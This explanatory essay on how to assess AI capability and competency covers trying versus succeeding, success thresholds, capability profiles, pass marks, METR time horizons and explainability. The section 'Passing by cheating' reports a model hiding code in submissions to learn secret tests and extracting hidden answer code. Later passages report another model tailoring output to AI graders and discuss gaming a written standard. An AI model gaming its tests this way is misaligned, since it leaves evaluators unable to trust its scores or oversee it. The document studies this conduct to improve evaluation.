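*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) calls a test sound if every output that passes meets the intended goal, and complete if every output that meets the goal passes. The coding test was incomplete because it rejected good code. The BERT test is harder to classify because its soundness depends on the goal. The answers it passed were correct, so it was sound if the goal was correct answers, but it was unsound if the goal was answers reached by working out what follows from what. Many disputes about what a model can do depend on which of these goals the speaker has in mind.

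### What it means for a model to try

Harding and Sharadin use the example of Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. One correct verdict is weak evidence that he can, since he may have been lucky, like the pianist who hit keys at random. Ability therefore requires reliable success, though not in all conditions, because Kevin still has his ability in a badly lit room where he cannot use it.

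These points suggest a definition that Harding and Sharadin think most AI researchers use: a model can do X if there are background conditions, such as a style of prompt, in which it reliably does X.

They reject this definition because Kevin could be reliable for the wrong reason. He may have memorised the vases and their labels, or he may be judging by the vases' condition, if the forgeries happen to be battered and the originals well kept. Language models can also succeed for the wrong reason. GPT-4, for instance, had largely memorised a collection of cause-and-effect pairs that researchers use to test causal reasoning.

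Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition from an old tradition in the philosophy of human ability, which holds that someone who would do X if they tried can do X. In their version, a model can do X if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X when it tries.

Trying usually involves an intention, but Harding and Sharadin do not assume that language models have intentions. They say a model tries to do X when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing X. They propose a behavioural test, in which the output should change when the evaluator alters something that matters to X and stay the same when the alteration is irrelevant to X.

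Suppose a model answers "57" to "What is 23 + 34?" If it is adding, the answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but not when the word "plus" replaces the plus sign. Now suppose the prompt began with an instruction to answer 57 to every question. The answer is still correct, but it would stay at 57 if 23 became 24, so the model is not adding.

In one protocol, an evaluator asks a model many questions under several sets of conditions, uses a test chosen in advance to identify and discard outputs that were not attempts, and calculates the success rate for the rest. For example, a model might get 570 of 1,000 sums right and respond to another 400 with refusals or irrelevant text. Its success rate would be 57 per cent on all the questions but 95 per cent on the 600 it attempted.

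Training and prompting can change how often a model attempts a task or how often its attempts succeed. Developers often train a model on human preferences between its answers, which makes it far less likely to produce hate speech. Harding and Sharadin argue that such training mostly changes how often the model tries and leaves its ability intact. They cite as evidence that a little further training undoes the effect and that suitable prompts get round it. Asking a model to reason step by step, by contrast, makes its attempts more likely to succeed. Putting worked examples in the prompt helps partly by getting the model to attempt the right task.

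However, the protocol can score a model too highly. A model might add two-digit numbers correctly but answer "0" whenever the numbers are longer. Its answers to the longer sums do not change with the digits, so the test classes them as non-attempts, the evaluator discards them, and the model gets a perfect score for addition. Harding and Sharadin partly anticipate this by advising caution when a model attempts only a narrow range of questions. An evaluator should report how many outputs were discarded and which questions they came from.

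Systematic mistakes cause a different difficulty. Consider a model that adds each column but never carries, so that it gives 52 for 27 + 35. It passes the behavioural test, because its answers change with the numbers and not with the phrasing, so by that test it is trying to add and failing. Yet "adding without carrying" predicts its answers better than "adding" does. If the best explanation is the one that predicts best, the model is trying to add without carrying and succeeding every time. Harding and Sharadin want to allow for models that try and fail, so they need a reason to prefer the explanation that the model is trying to add. We have such a reason with people, because we can ask a child what they were trying to work out.

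They acknowledge other limits. Some abilities, such as translation, leave little or no room for irrelevant changes, because nearly any change to the sentence matters. The test also cannot distinguish two abilities that always produce the same behaviour, as understanding language and tracking statistics about words might. For such cases they suggest looking at the computations inside the model.

Harding and Sharadin also discuss a hypothetical model trained so effectively that no prompt could get it to try to produce hate speech. The model seems to have lost the ability, although it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Philosophers have met the same problem with people, and Harding and Sharadin can borrow their solution, which is that an agent is able to X only if some action leading to X is practically available to it. An action is available to a language model to the extent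 that the model is likely to produce text that carries it out.

Harding and Sharadin's definition also bears on the choice of harness. They identify a language model with its architecture and parameters, and count prompts, settings and most surrounding software as background conditions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) adopts this separation and lists tools and limits on computation among the conditions. Since a model only has to succeed under some conditions to count as capable, Harding and Sharadin recommend comparing models by testing each under the conditions that suit it best. By that rule, the higher of Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores is the better guide to what the model can do. But they add that especially complex surrounding software may amount to a new model.

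### How often is "reliably"?

Harding and Sharadin leave the success rate open because the right one depends on the ability. For example, a model that produces hate speech in even one situation may be cause for concern. Other researchers have set specific success rates.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, define capability separately for each problem. A model is capable of solving a problem if its chance of success on one attempt is at least 0.125, because eight attempts will then produce at least one correct answer on average. It is incapable if the chance is below about 0.023. This lower threshold comes from a statistical rule of thumb that if 128 attempts all fail, the true success rate is probably below 3/128. Problems in between are transitional.

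An average of one success in eight attempts is a weaker standard than it sounds, since a model exactly at the threshold fails all eight attempts about 34 per cent of the time. One correct answer among several wrong ones may be enough for a mathematics problem with an automatic checker, but a bakery can't rely on a truck that delivers one load in eight. The threshold would also credit a random guesser with the ability to answer any four-option question, because guessing succeeds a quarter of the time. Wang and colleagues avoid this by using problems that need an exact answer.

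They introduced the thresholds to settle whether reinforcement learning that rewards a model for answers a program can check gives it new capabilities or only brings out ones it already had. Suppose a problem has five independent steps and the model gets each right with probability 0.3. It solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024, so it is capable of each step but not of the whole problem. If training raises the probability for each step to 0.7, the probability of solving the whole problem rises to about 0.168, which crosses the threshold.

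To test this, Wang and colleagues trained models on single operations in four unfamiliar algebraic systems, one based on the moves of a Rubik's cube. They then gave the models 800 problems that each chain two to five operations together. The models' success rates on whole problems closely followed the product of their success rates on the steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Wang and colleagues conclude that training can create new capabilities. The results are also compatible with the view that the model had the relevant skills all along and only became more consistent. The two views differ on whether consistency is part of a capability, and by the definition used here it is at least part of competency.

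A single success rate can hide this difference. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) uses a hypothetical model that attempts each of ten tasks four times. If the model solves six tasks every time and the others never, it lacks the capability for four tasks but is reliable on the rest. If it instead solves nine tasks at least once but none on all four attempts, it is capable of almost every task but reliable on none. The overall success rate could be 60 per cent in both cases. Reporting both the share of tasks solved at least once and the share solved every time distinguishes the two cases. Both shares are 60 per cent in the first case, while in the second they are 90 per cent and zero.

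Repeated success at one task cannot show that a model's ability carries over to others. The 2026 paper on closed-loop evaluation therefore tests for a stable pattern across "capability slices", which are groups of items with similar conditions, task types, solution methods and required outputs. This rules out a single lucky answer, but BERT would still have done well on any slice where its word-matching rule worked. Stability indicates a skill only if the items differ in ways that would expose a shortcut.

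### Inferring a profile from many results

Most tasks require several skills at once, so a single failure does not show which skill was missing, but the pattern of results across different tasks can. Suppose two trucks each make equal numbers of four kinds of run, which combine a short or long route with clear or faint sensor signals. Truck A plans long routes successfully 90 per cent of the time but reads faint signals correctly only 30 per cent of the time. Truck B's percentages are the reverse. Neither truck has trouble with short routes or clear signals. A run with a long route and faint signals requires both skills, so the chance of success is the product of the two chances.

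| Kind of run | Truck A | Truck B |
|---|---|---|
| Short route, clear signals | 100% | 100% |
| Long route, clear signals | 90% | 30% |
| Short route, faint signals | 30% | 90% |
| Long route, faint signals | 27% | 27% |
| Average | 62% | 62% |

The trucks have the same average, and the hardest runs do not distinguish them either. The two middle rows show which skill each truck lacks. If the bakery's new customer lives at the end of a long road with excellent sensors, the dispatcher should send truck A.

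*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) turns this reasoning into a statistical method. The evaluator first describes each task by its demands, such as how far away a reward is. The agent has an unknown profile of capability levels, biases and noise, which accounts for otherwise unexplained variation. The evaluator then writes down how demands and profile combine to produce success. For each capability, the method subtracts the demand from the agent's level and converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. If a task needs two capabilities and neither can make up for the other, the method multiplies the two numbers, as in the table.

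The calculation starts with no firm assumption about the agent's profile. It uses Bayes' rule to find which profiles make the agent's successes and failures likely, and the spread of those profiles shows how uncertain the estimate is. The evaluator can then use the model to predict the agent's chance of success on a new task from its profile and the task's demands. Standard psychological methods usually estimate a person's ability relative to a population of test-takers. This method needs only one agent's results, which suits AI because the population of systems keeps changing.

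Burden and colleagues first applied the method to 68 agents from the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which agents search for rewards in a three-dimensional arena. They knew nothing about how the agents worked, and used results from 69 simple tasks to estimate each agent's navigation, visual ability, preference for left or right, and noise. The task demands set the scales, so navigation runs from 0 to 5.3 and vision from 0 to 1.9. An agent called Juohmaru, which succeeded on 54 per cent of tasks, scored 2.50 for navigation and 0.92 for vision. It did worse as rewards became smaller or more distant, as the model predicts. The uncertainty was large, with a standard deviation of 1.08 for navigation. Another agent, sparklemotion, succeeded on 36 per cent of tasks in a pattern that fitted the demands poorly, and the method estimated that it had low abilities and more noise.

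To test the predictions, they held back a random fifth of the tasks, estimated the profiles from the rest, and repeated this 15 times. They measured error by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the result, with success counting as 1 and failure as 0. For agents with success rates between 20 and 70 per cent, the profiles predicted results better than the agents' average success rates did. For an agent that almost always succeeds or almost always fails, the average is already a good prediction. The held-back tasks came from the same simple set, so the test is evidence that the profiles carry over to similar tasks, but little evidence about very different ones.

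Nobody knew the competitors' true abilities, so Burden and colleagues also ran a blind trial in which one team invented 30 agents for a test of object permanence, the understanding that hidden things continue to exist. The other team received only the results and had to work out the agents' profiles. Its descriptions were correct for about 75 per cent of the agents, and it was especially good at finding the single weakness of agents that were otherwise strong. The typical error in estimating object permanence was 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, but 0.13 for the 13 agents whose designs used only features included in the statistical model.

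The method misjudged an agent that had object permanence only in tasks with cups. The model had no variable for the type of task, so the agent's failures on other tasks led to the conclusion that it lacked object permanence altogether. The method also missed "fraudsters", agents that imitated object permanence by strategies such as going to the last place where the reward was visible. Evaluators can distinguish such a strategy from the real ability only if they include a task on which the two produce different results. No calculation can make up for the lack of such a task, so the method depends on the evaluator's knowledge of possible shortcuts.

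An evaluator can test which skill a model lacks, rather than infer it, by supplying the results of the other skills. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) proposes this for models that process images as well as text. Suppose a model has to read two values off a chart and then compare them. The evaluator measures how well it compares them with no help, with the correct values, and with wrong ones. If it does much better with the correct values, the problem was reading the chart. The result with wrong values shows how much an earlier mistake misleads it. This method requires the evaluator to know which steps a task depends on, and any step they overlook will still affect the result.

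Profiles could also help employers decide which work to give a system. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates eight capabilities, derives the requirements of workplace tasks from questionnaires, and combines the two into suitability scores. Its check on 20 artificial agents with known profiles shows that the estimates can fail to establish an agent's overall level of ability. This happens when the statistical model gives each agent its own constant, which raises or lowers its chances of success on every task, because a high constant then looks the same in the data as high ability all round. The estimates still show the agent's relative strengths and weaknesses, so an employer would learn which kinds of task the system is better at, but not whether it is good enough at any of them.

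### How far a skill has to carry

Fraudsters and shortcuts both produce many right answers, which raises the question of what a skill consists of. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a skill must be general. On their view, a network that has learnt a general method of addition is competent at it, even if people add differently, but a giant table of memorised sums is not, because it has no answer for a sum outside the table. They accuse those who demand human-like methods of "mechanistic chauvinism". Harding and Sharadin likewise accept that Kevin can detect forgeries if his rule of thumb gives the right verdict on every vase. The rule counts against him only if it fails on some vases.

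Anyone who claims that a model has a skill therefore needs to say where the skill applies. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) expresses this as f|_A ≈ g, which means that model f behaves approximately like the ideal function g on inputs in domain A. BERT could judge inferences in a domain where word overlap is a good guide, but not in a larger one. The same work also gives an alternative definition based on the model's internals, under which a model can add if any of its circuits can add, even if that circuit is never active. By this definition, the network that was learning clock arithmetic would have had the skill before its answers showed it. This definition is less useful to someone who has to rely on the answers, although knowing how a model reaches them can help to show where they will stop being right.

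An agent can be competent without having the general skill if the domain is narrow enough. Harding and Sharadin imagine that Kevin, who has no general ability to detect Ming forgeries, does his job perfectly because the auctioneer employs him to examine only vases he has memorised. Similarly, a truck with a memorised route for every possible position of the gang could deliver competently for a bakery with one customer and an unchanging road network, but its lack of the general skill would show if a road closed.

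## Who sets the standard, and how strict it is

The truck with memorised routes satisfies the bakery, which only wants its doughnuts delivered. The city whose streets it uses has other concerns, and so does the dispatcher who decides whether to send it out tonight.

### One truck, three evaluators

Suppose the bakery has records of 200 runs, 160 on dry days and 40 on wet ones. The truck arrived within the hour on 156 of the dry runs and 28 of the wet ones. It also received five police tickets.

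The owner looks at the accounts for the whole period and wants 90 per cent of loads to arrive within the hour. The truck delivered 184 out of 200 on time, or 92 per cent, so it passes.

The dispatcher has to decide whether to send the truck on a single run. Suppose a load that arrives on time earns the bakery £200, and a late or stolen one costs it £600. If p is the probability of success, the run is worth making when 200p is more than 600(1 − p), or when p is above 0.75. On a wet day the truck's probability of success is below that threshold, and each run loses the bakery £40 on average. More generally, if a success gains G and a failure loses L, the threshold is L/(G + L).

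The city official doesn't care about doughnuts and allows one ticket per 100 runs.

| Evaluator | Standard | Truck's record | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 90% on time over all runs | 92% | Pass |
| Dispatcher, dry day | 75% on time | 97.5% | Pass |
| Dispatcher, wet day | 75% on time | 70% | Fail |
| City official | At most 1 ticket per 100 runs | 2.5 | Fail |

These verdicts do not conflict, because they concern different outcomes or different conditions. Nothing in the table determines whose standard should prevail. The city can take the truck off the road even if the owner is pleased with it, but that power comes from the city's legal authority and is unrelated to the truck's competency.

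### Where standards come from

Israelsen and colleagues leave specifying the standard to external human evaluators, who may be the users or customers, the company that deploys the agent, a profession or a regulator.

The Remote Labor Index, for example, assesses AI agents' work from the customer's point of view. The agents get real freelance projects in fields such as architecture and animation. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work and judge whether a client would accept it (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). The research organisation Epoch AI took the employer's point of view when it tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) say they judged the models by the standards they expect of people.

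The person who needs the work and the person who tests the agent can have separate roles. *Assessing artificial intelligence capabilities*, by Avrin, describes the practice of LNE, the French national metrology laboratory, which has evaluated AI systems more than 950 times since 2008. Whoever pays for the evaluation and has the practical need defines the tasks. The evaluator checks that the criteria can be made objective and that suitable test data are available. The evaluator must also have no conflict of interest with the participants.

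LNE also holds a dry run to check that the plan is realistic given what the systems can do. This makes sense for a competition, since a test that every system fails can't rank them. But it can also shift the standard towards what current systems can do, which may be less than the job requires.

The roles are harder to separate for the most advanced models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. In its June summary, METR (2026) concluded that the model did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI set that threshold in its own safety framework, and its communications and legal staff had to approve METR's text. METR understood that they would check only for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions. It still warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

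Regulators may eventually take over part of this role. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes requirements for independent audits slowly taking shape in state laws, agreements with the White House and negotiations in Congress. For now, companies decide how much access outside evaluators get. When METR reported in November 2026 on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, so outsiders could not check how well it supported the conclusion.

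### Fixed criteria and comparisons

A criterion-referenced standard sets a level that anyone may reach, as a driving test does. A norm-referenced standard compares performers with one another, as when an employer hires the ten best applicants. The ticket rule is criterion-referenced. It would be norm-referenced if the official instead required the truck to do at least as well as human drivers, who average three tickets per 100 runs. The truck would pass with 2.5, but it would fail the next year if the human average fell to two, even if the truck drove exactly as before.

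Someone choosing between agents needs to compare them, and which one does better depends on the tasks. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that Astra scored 166 on Epoch's general index of capabilities, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On software engineering alone, Fable led 167 to 164.

Someone deciding whether to delegate work at all needs a criterion, because the best agent available may still not be good enough. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models Epoch tested on its own work met the standard for employees, including the two at the top of the index. In the earlier round, the leaders had averaged 65 per cent of the available marks.

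The Remote Labor Index combines the two kinds of standard. It compares agents' work with a professional's, but the professional's work on each project stays the same, so an agent's score does not fall when its rivals improve. The best agent completed 2.5 per cent of projects to the required quality when the index began, and Fable 5 later reached 15.8 per cent. That is about six times the earlier rate, but a client would still have to reject about five projects in six.

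### Setting a pass mark

Once an examining body has chosen a fixed criterion, it has to decide how many marks are enough. A round number such as 50 per cent would be lenient on an easy test and harsh on a difficult one. Many professional examiners therefore use a method that William Angoff of the American organisation Educational Testing Service described in 1971.

The examiners recruit a panel of people who know the profession. Each judge imagines a borderline candidate, someone only just competent enough to pass, and estimates the probability that this candidate would answer each question correctly. The sum of a judge's estimates is the score they expect the borderline candidate to get, and the pass mark is the average of the judges' sums. Suppose three judges assess a five-question test for delivery drivers.

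| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Sum | 3.50 | 3.10 | 2.55 | 3.05 |

The pass mark is 3.05 out of 5, or 61 per cent. On a more realistic test of 100 questions of similar difficulty, a candidate would need 61 correct answers. Judge A alone would have required 70 and judge C only 51. Examiners often let the judges discuss such differences, show them how real candidates did, and ask them to estimate again. This usually brings their estimates closer together, though agreement does not prove that they have chosen the right level.

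The method is harder to apply to AI. Judges can imagine a borderline driver because they have met many, and people who can answer the hard questions can usually answer the easy ones. AI agents' abilities are much more uneven. An agent might score 70 and still get question 1 wrong, which hardly any competent driver would do.

A total score lets strength on one question make up for weakness on another. The alternative is to make some requirements compulsory. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a legal benchmark, Harvey LAB-AA, on which work with a material factual error, such as an invented citation, scores zero on the main measure. A lawyer would probably find that reasonable, since good drafting doesn't make up for citing an invented case.

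### Time horizons and reliability

METR's time horizon is a well-known measure of AI progress that makes the required success rate explicit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. It measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works, since agents are usually several times faster than people.

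METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, in most cases by paying people to attempt it. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, an agent then makes six separate attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time. The curve can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the human time, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and k determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. The 80 per cent horizon is the shorter time at which the same curve reaches 0.8.

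On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. Both figures come from one curve fitted to one set of attempts. They imply a slope, k, of about 0.58, which would put the 98 per cent horizon at about 22 seconds.

That last figure is unreliable. According to a January note on the measure's limitations by one of its main developers at METR (2026), measuring a 99 per cent horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. Faulty tasks would also have to be much rarer than one in a hundred, or even a perfect agent could appear to fail too often. Yet some work is only worth automating at a success rate of 98 per cent or more, according to the same note. By the dispatcher's formula, 98 per cent is the right threshold when a failure costs 49 times what a success earns.

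The required success rate also affects how fast progress seems. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent and 25 minutes at 80 per cent. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, the 50 per cent horizon therefore more than doubled, while the 80 per cent horizon rose by two minutes.

This comparison is less reliable than it looks. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.5's longer horizon runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The curve also has only two adjustable parameters, so it can't fit easy and hard tasks separately, and better results on long tasks can lower the 80 per cent horizon.

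Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. He found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AIs as tasks that take 30 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. So going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A small change in ability could therefore move an 80 per cent horizon a long way within the range where both models' horizons lie.

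An agent with a 50 per cent success rate overall can still succeed or fail consistently on particular tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The agent can therefore do about two-thirds of these tasks if one success in six attempts is enough, but about one-third if it has to succeed every time.

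OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra met the stricter standard, a correct answer on all five attempts, for 62.5 per cent of the questions in AA-AnalystAgent, a test that uses real spreadsheets and reports. Its average success rate could be anywhere from 62.5 per cent, if it always failed on the other questions, to 92.5 per cent, if it got each of them right four times out of five.

Even a perfect record supports only a limited claim about reliability. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts at a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. An agent with a true success rate of 78 per cent would still have about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. Comparable evidence of 98 per cent reliability would require about 149 successes in a row.

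A security official, however, would have reason for alarm at a much lower success rate, even one in 12, because an attacker who can try repeatedly needs to get in only once. A company that used the same agent to test its defences every night would want it to succeed far more often.

### Which people to compare it with

Time horizons also depend on whose time METR measures. Its testers are skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. They start each task unfamiliar with the project, much like new employees. Someone who already knows the code would often finish a "two-hour task" in less than two hours.

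METR combines the times of successful testers with a geometric mean, which reduces the influence of very slow attempts. If three people take one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is 2 hours 20 minutes. METR estimates that ordinary averages would make task times about 25 per cent longer overall.

METR leaves out failed human attempts because testers often failed for irrelevant reasons. But when someone gives up after six hours, that may also be evidence that the task takes longer than six hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking such failures into account raises models' horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore safer to quote than any one model's horizon, though an employer needs the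 horizon to decide what to delegate.

The choice of tasks can matter even more than the choice of people. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares METR's benchmark with figures that AI companies released about their own work. He puts the 80 per cent horizon at about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, against 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's tasks. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools. The comparison is rough because the models, tasks and ways of estimating human time all differ. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most real work, with clear instructions and success criteria that a program can check.

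### Passing by cheating

A standard that covers only results leaves the agent free to choose its methods. LNE deliberately designs its task tests this way, so that a robot may fetch an object by any method its makers choose. This freedom becomes a problem when an agent finds a way to pass the test without doing the task.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its usual harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer.

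METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives Sol a 50 per cent horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 40 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that this puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. If METR counts the attempts as successes, the estimate exceeds 270 hours. If it discards them, the estimate is 71 hours, but the interval widens to between 13 and 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks have no results left. METR does not consider any of these figures robust, and it also considers its tasks unreliable for horizons above 16 hours.

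The three scoring rules measure different things. Counting cheating as failure shows how often the model does the work as instructed, which is what an employer usually wants to know. It may underestimate the model's skill, since a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding attempts that involve cheating is closer to a test of skill, like Harding and Sharadin's proposal to score only genuine attempts. But if the model tends to cheat when it is stuck, the remaining tasks may be the easier ones. Counting cheating as success shows how often the model can get past the grader, which would interest someone worried about the model evading checks.

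### The letter and the purpose

METR could call Sol's methods cheating because it had a rule against them. But an agent can also defeat the purpose of a standard without breaking any rule. Suppose the owner requires the truck to log 95 per cent of its loads as delivered within the hour, and the software logs a delivery as soon as the truck enters the customer's street. The truck meets the written standard even if it waits outside for half an hour while the doughnuts go stale.

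By the definition used here, the truck is competent by the written standard but may be incompetent by the one the owner had in mind. The owner should rewrite the standard, for example to count the customer's signed receipts. The new wording may have loopholes too, but an owner who can say what went wrong can usually close the loophole that caused the problem.

Such loopholes are especially hard to notice when the standard and the agent's reward use the same measure. If the designers reward the truck for each logged delivery and the owner counts logged deliveries, the truck will score well on both even when the log is wrong. The score then shows how well the agent pursues its reward, but not whether the reward reflects what anyone wants. This is the main reason to set the standard independently of the reward.

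Israelsen and colleagues distinguish reward from meta-utility, but in their delivery simulations they apply the partial-moment score to the truck's total reward, so a badly chosen reward would also distort the score. They propose a separate indicator for alignment with the user's intent but have not yet implemented it. In the meantime, an evaluator could avoid the problem by applying the same score to delivery times from the customers' receipts.

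An independent standard can still fail if the agent can work out how it will be graded. METR built its own tests, and Sol exploited them. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator thezvi similarly complains that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it. His evidence is mostly users' impressions, not a controlled test.

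Evaluators can respond by checking how the agent got its results. METR searches records of agents' attempts for signs of cheating, both automatically and by hand, and several people review the suspicious attempts. Evaluators can also have people score the work. METR found that agents score substantially lower when it assesses their work as a whole rather than only with automatic tests.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, included tasks of this kind. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff judged them. The staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

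Human judgement is slow and expensive, so most large benchmarks rely on automatic scoring. METR's note points out that developers can turn any automatically scored task into a training exercise, with the score as the reward. A standard that was independent of one model's reward may therefore not be independent of the next model's. LNE tries to prevent this by keeping test data secret until the evaluation is over. It then publishes the data to let others reproduce the results, so it needs new data for the next evaluation.

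## Assessing competency and explaining decisions

When evaluators search an agent's records for signs of cheating, they are asking two separate questions, how it got its results and whether the results were good enough. A competency assessment answers questions of the second kind, such as the dispatcher's "Is this truck good enough for tonight's run?" An engineer who reads the log the next morning and asks, "Why did it turn left at the bridge?" wants an explanation. The field of explainable AI (XAI) mostly works on questions like the engineer's.

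### Why an explanation does not settle competency

Explaining an agent's decisions is different from assessing its competency. An explanation describes how or why the agent reached a decision, whether the decision was good or bad. Competency is the degree to which the agent would meet a standard. An engineer may therefore be able to explain the decisions of two self-driving trucks equally well even though only one meets the standard.

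| | Engineers can explain its turns | Nobody can explain its turns |
|---|---|---|
| Competent | A planner that logs the expected reward of each road and delivers 95% of loads on time | A neural network that delivers 95% of loads on time |
| Not competent | A planner that treats a silent sensor as proof that the gang is elsewhere | A neural network that the gang catches on most runs |

The truck that drove into the gang in heavy rain had a planner whose sensor gave no signal. The engineer can fully explain that turn, but the truck still lost its doughnuts.

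An engineer who knew the whole policy, the road network and the gang's habits could assess competency by simulating thousands of runs and comparing the results with the dispatcher's standard. That assessment needs a context and a standard, and an explanation of a single left turn includes neither.

Conversely, a success rate can establish competency without explaining the agent's decisions. The bakery's truck arrived on time on 156 of 160 dry days. If those days were typical, its true success rate on dry days is probably between 94 and 99 per cent, well above the 75 per cent the dispatcher needs. The dispatcher can rely on this estimate whether the software is a planner or a neural network that no one can interpret.

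The two questions also come up at different times. The dispatcher has to decide before the truck leaves, when it hasn't made any turns to explain.

### Where the two overlap

Israelsen and colleagues separate the questions similarly. Their method treats the agent's way of deciding as given and assesses only whether it is adequate for the task. They argue that explanation methods usually presuppose an agent that can already do the task, so these methods cannot help the agent judge whether it should have the task. An earlier survey, *Dave...I can assure you ...that it’s going to be all right* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2019), linked the distinction to delegation. People delegate partly to avoid complicated reasoning, and having to study the machine's reasoning would defeat that purpose. A supervisor therefore cares more about whether the agent can do the task as intended than about exactly how it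 does it.

Not everyone in the field separates assessing competency from explaining decisions. Israelsen and colleagues report that Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *A Survey of Algorithmic Methods for Competency Self-Assessments in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, treat self-assessment as a special problem within explainable AI, because an agent that compares its predicted results with a standard can justify its belief that it will succeed. But this justifies the agent's forecast without explaining its individual decisions, such as the left turn at the bridge.

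Norton, Admoni and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-robot Teams* that competency assessment and explainable AI overlap, but neither contains the other. They cite three questions that explainable AI tries to answer: how the system works, what mistakes it can make, and why it just did what it did. The question about mistakes clearly bears on competency. However, a list of possible mistakes may not show whether the system will be useful today, and a robot can judge whether it will be useful without explaining its judgment.

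They also describe three increasingly sophisticated forms of self-assessment. The simplest is an estimate of how likely the robot is to succeed, and the next is a set of measurements that predict or limit its performance. The most sophisticated is a causal explanation, which differs from explaining a decision because it explains the robot's claim about its own proficiency. In their example, a robot that fetches parts for a gearbox warns that it will probably drop a bin of screws, and its human partner asks why its confidence is low. A useful answer might be that the bin is heavier than any the robot has lifted. The partner could then remove some screws, which they would not have known to do from the warning alone.

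### Judging an untested context

A success rate covers only the contexts in which someone has measured it, and every new job differs a little from the tests. Suppose two trucks have each delivered 95 per cent of their loads on time in the same town. One locates the gang with ground sensors, while the other follows routes that avoid the places the gang usually goes. The bakery now opens a shop in a second town, which has equally good sensors and a gang with different habits. The bakery cannot choose between the trucks from their identical records, but it can if it knows why each truck succeeded.

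Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, give a purer example, in which two programs predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of past observations and gets 83 per cent of a test right. The other computes d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t the time, and gets 76 per cent right because the formula ignores air resistance. An imaginary Dr Benchmark thinks performance is at least part of understanding, and so concludes that the program with the table understands falling objects better. Dr Decode thinks performance is only indirect evidence of understanding, and prefers the equation because it represents how distance depends on time.

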